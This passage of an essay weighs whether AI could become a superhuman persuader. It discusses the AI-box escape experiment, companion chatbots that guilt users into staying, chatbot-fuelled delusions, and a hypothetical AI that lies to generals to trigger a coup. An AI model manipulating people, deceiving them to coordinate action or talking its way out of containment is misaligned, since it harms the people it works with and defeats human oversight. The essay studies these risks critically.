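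Hitler is the best example of the power of words, since people who hated him reportedly became supporters after hearing him speak. But his party also beat up its opponents, and once in power it controlled the press and jailed its critics. Historians' estimates that he had 90% approval during the war are hard to interpret because expressing disapproval was dangerous. Con artists rely on talk more than dictators do. A con artist tells victims what they want to hear, invents a reason to hurry, and reminds them that the decision was their own if they waver later.

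Persuasion excludes force and payment, so some of this record isn't persuasion. People in the debate don't always agree on that definition. One of them spent a year and a half denying that superhuman persuasion could ever exist, because they thought it meant ordinary talk that somehow makes people agree. Then a friend explained that others were counting blackmail, bribery, deception and drugs. Some who believe in superhuman persuasion do mean ordinary talk, and argue that an AI with the combined skills of the best salespeople, politicians and cult leaders could persuade most people through talk alone.

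Without force or payment, persuaders can still use friendship, group pressure, repetition and lies. The limits on argument barely apply to group pressure. A cult member can privately reject every doctrine and still go along with the group because he would lose all his friends if he left. Rhetoric, broadly defined, includes the choice of speaker, so a trusted friend's influence gives the rival view some support. But these cases barely support the claim that rewording the same facts can move people without limit. They show that influence has a high ceiling when someone controls who a person spends time with and what that person loses by disagreeing.

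### Two tests of resolve

The AI-box experiment is the best-known attempt to test whether talk alone is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, devised it in 2002 to answer people who proposed keeping an advanced AI on an isolated computer. Yudkowsky played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They typed to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or make real threats, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first test and $20 in the second if he failed. Both gatekeepers let him out, although they had said they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds.

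Supporters seldom mention Yudkowsky's later games, which he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). After people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, he played three more times at these higher stakes. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers weren't a random sample, and in the first two tests they stood to lose only the price of lunch. A gatekeeper who worried about AI might have let Yudkowsky out to show others that boxes don't work, a motive that would not justify releasing a real AI. Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal. The players also agreed never to reveal what they said, so nobody else can tell whether he used an argument, a frame or an appeal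 to friendship. He says only that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". The experiment does show that a human can sometimes use text to persuade, in one evening, some people who are sure they can't be persuaded.

In June 2025 a newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, ran a looser test on himself. He opened a market on whether anyone could persuade him to settle it as "yes", promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and allowed anything except violence and other crimes. He thought he had about an 80% chance of holding out. A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many of them tried to persuade him. They threatened to give his market bad ratings, sent pictures of cats and offered to organise a game of hide-and-seek. One user, Tony, wrote to him daily, alternating between hostile and friendly messages, then met him in person.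 Several people pledged money to charities on the last day, and the writer settled the market as "yes".

The pledges came to about $4,000, though he thought people might have given half of it anyway. Tony's side bet with his son, and the fact that the outcome would become a family story, were also important influences. Payment, guilt and acquaintance together won the contest, and one critic replied that it had mainly revealed the writer's price. The writer also concluded that persuasion provokes resistance, since each push for "yes" led the other side to push harder for "no". The critic pointed out that peer pressure does the opposite. When one person at a party urges a guest to drink, others join in until the whole room is chanting.

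### Relationships with machines

If the great persuaders relied on relationships, the most relevant question about AI may be whether people form relationships with it. Many already do. In January 2023, one person who had asked a chatbot to play his girlfriend reported becoming attached to it and beginning to question whether it was right to keep it contained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Apparently, no chatbot had tried to organise them.

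Researchers have started to measure this attachment. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. The heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with, and the researchers didn't test whether dependent users were easier to persuade.

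Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School came closer to testing influence. They studied 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Getting someone to change their vote or send money would be much harder than getting a few more minutes of chat. Still, the chatbots kept people talking without giving a reason or redescribing a fact.

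It is more worrying that some people reportedly develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots and damage their lives as a result. These cases are rare, and many of the people may have been vulnerable beforehand, so they don't prove that AI can already take over a mind, though some writers think they do. A persuader also has to lead people to a conclusion it chose, and a chatbot that agrees with someone's growing delusion isn't doing that.

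Nobody seems to have run the most important experiment here, in which people talk to an AI companion for months before it argues for something. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues lasted long enough, but it used an assistant for everyday tasks, not a companion.

### Superhuman without magic

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) says an AI would count as a superhuman persuader if it were substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Muhammad at building a religious movement. This standard doesn't require impossibly good arguments or "cognitive exploits", which are inputs that hijack a person's thinking as a hacker's code hijacks a program. Linch also ranks persuasive ability in rough tiers.

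| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person |
| Median professional | A typical salesperson making sales, or a diplomat negotiating |
| Peak human | The best people at their own speciality, such as Clinton in face-to-face political discussion |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak in several important ways |

Linch ranks the AIs of mid-2026 between professionals and the best human persuaders in laboratory conversations, but a tier lower in the real world. One reason for the lower ranking is that people in sales and similar jobs seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. Programmers adopted language models much faster, as one would expect in a field where AI does many tasks at a professional level.

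Linch's definition covers methods that fit neither side of the dispute over argument and framing. One is changing what people think others will do. Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup only if he expected the rest to join. An AI could tell each of them privately that the other nine had agreed, and if they all believed it, they would all join. The message is short and a general could reject it, most easily by phoning a colleague, so the AI's success would depend on whether he dared to call. Another method is diplomacy, much of which consists of finding terms that both sides prefer to no deal. Binder expects AI to be superhumanly good at this.

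Linch's position is therefore compatible with a fairly low ceiling on how persuasive arguments can be. An AI could be no better than a champion debater at defending a road charge and still be better than any human at choosing whom to approach, what to offer and when to wait.

Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to reach this level soon. But since November 2026, when the evaluation group METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Linch has considered it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself. If it arrives afterward, the first superhuman persuaders may be far more capable in other ways than any system researchers have tested on people.
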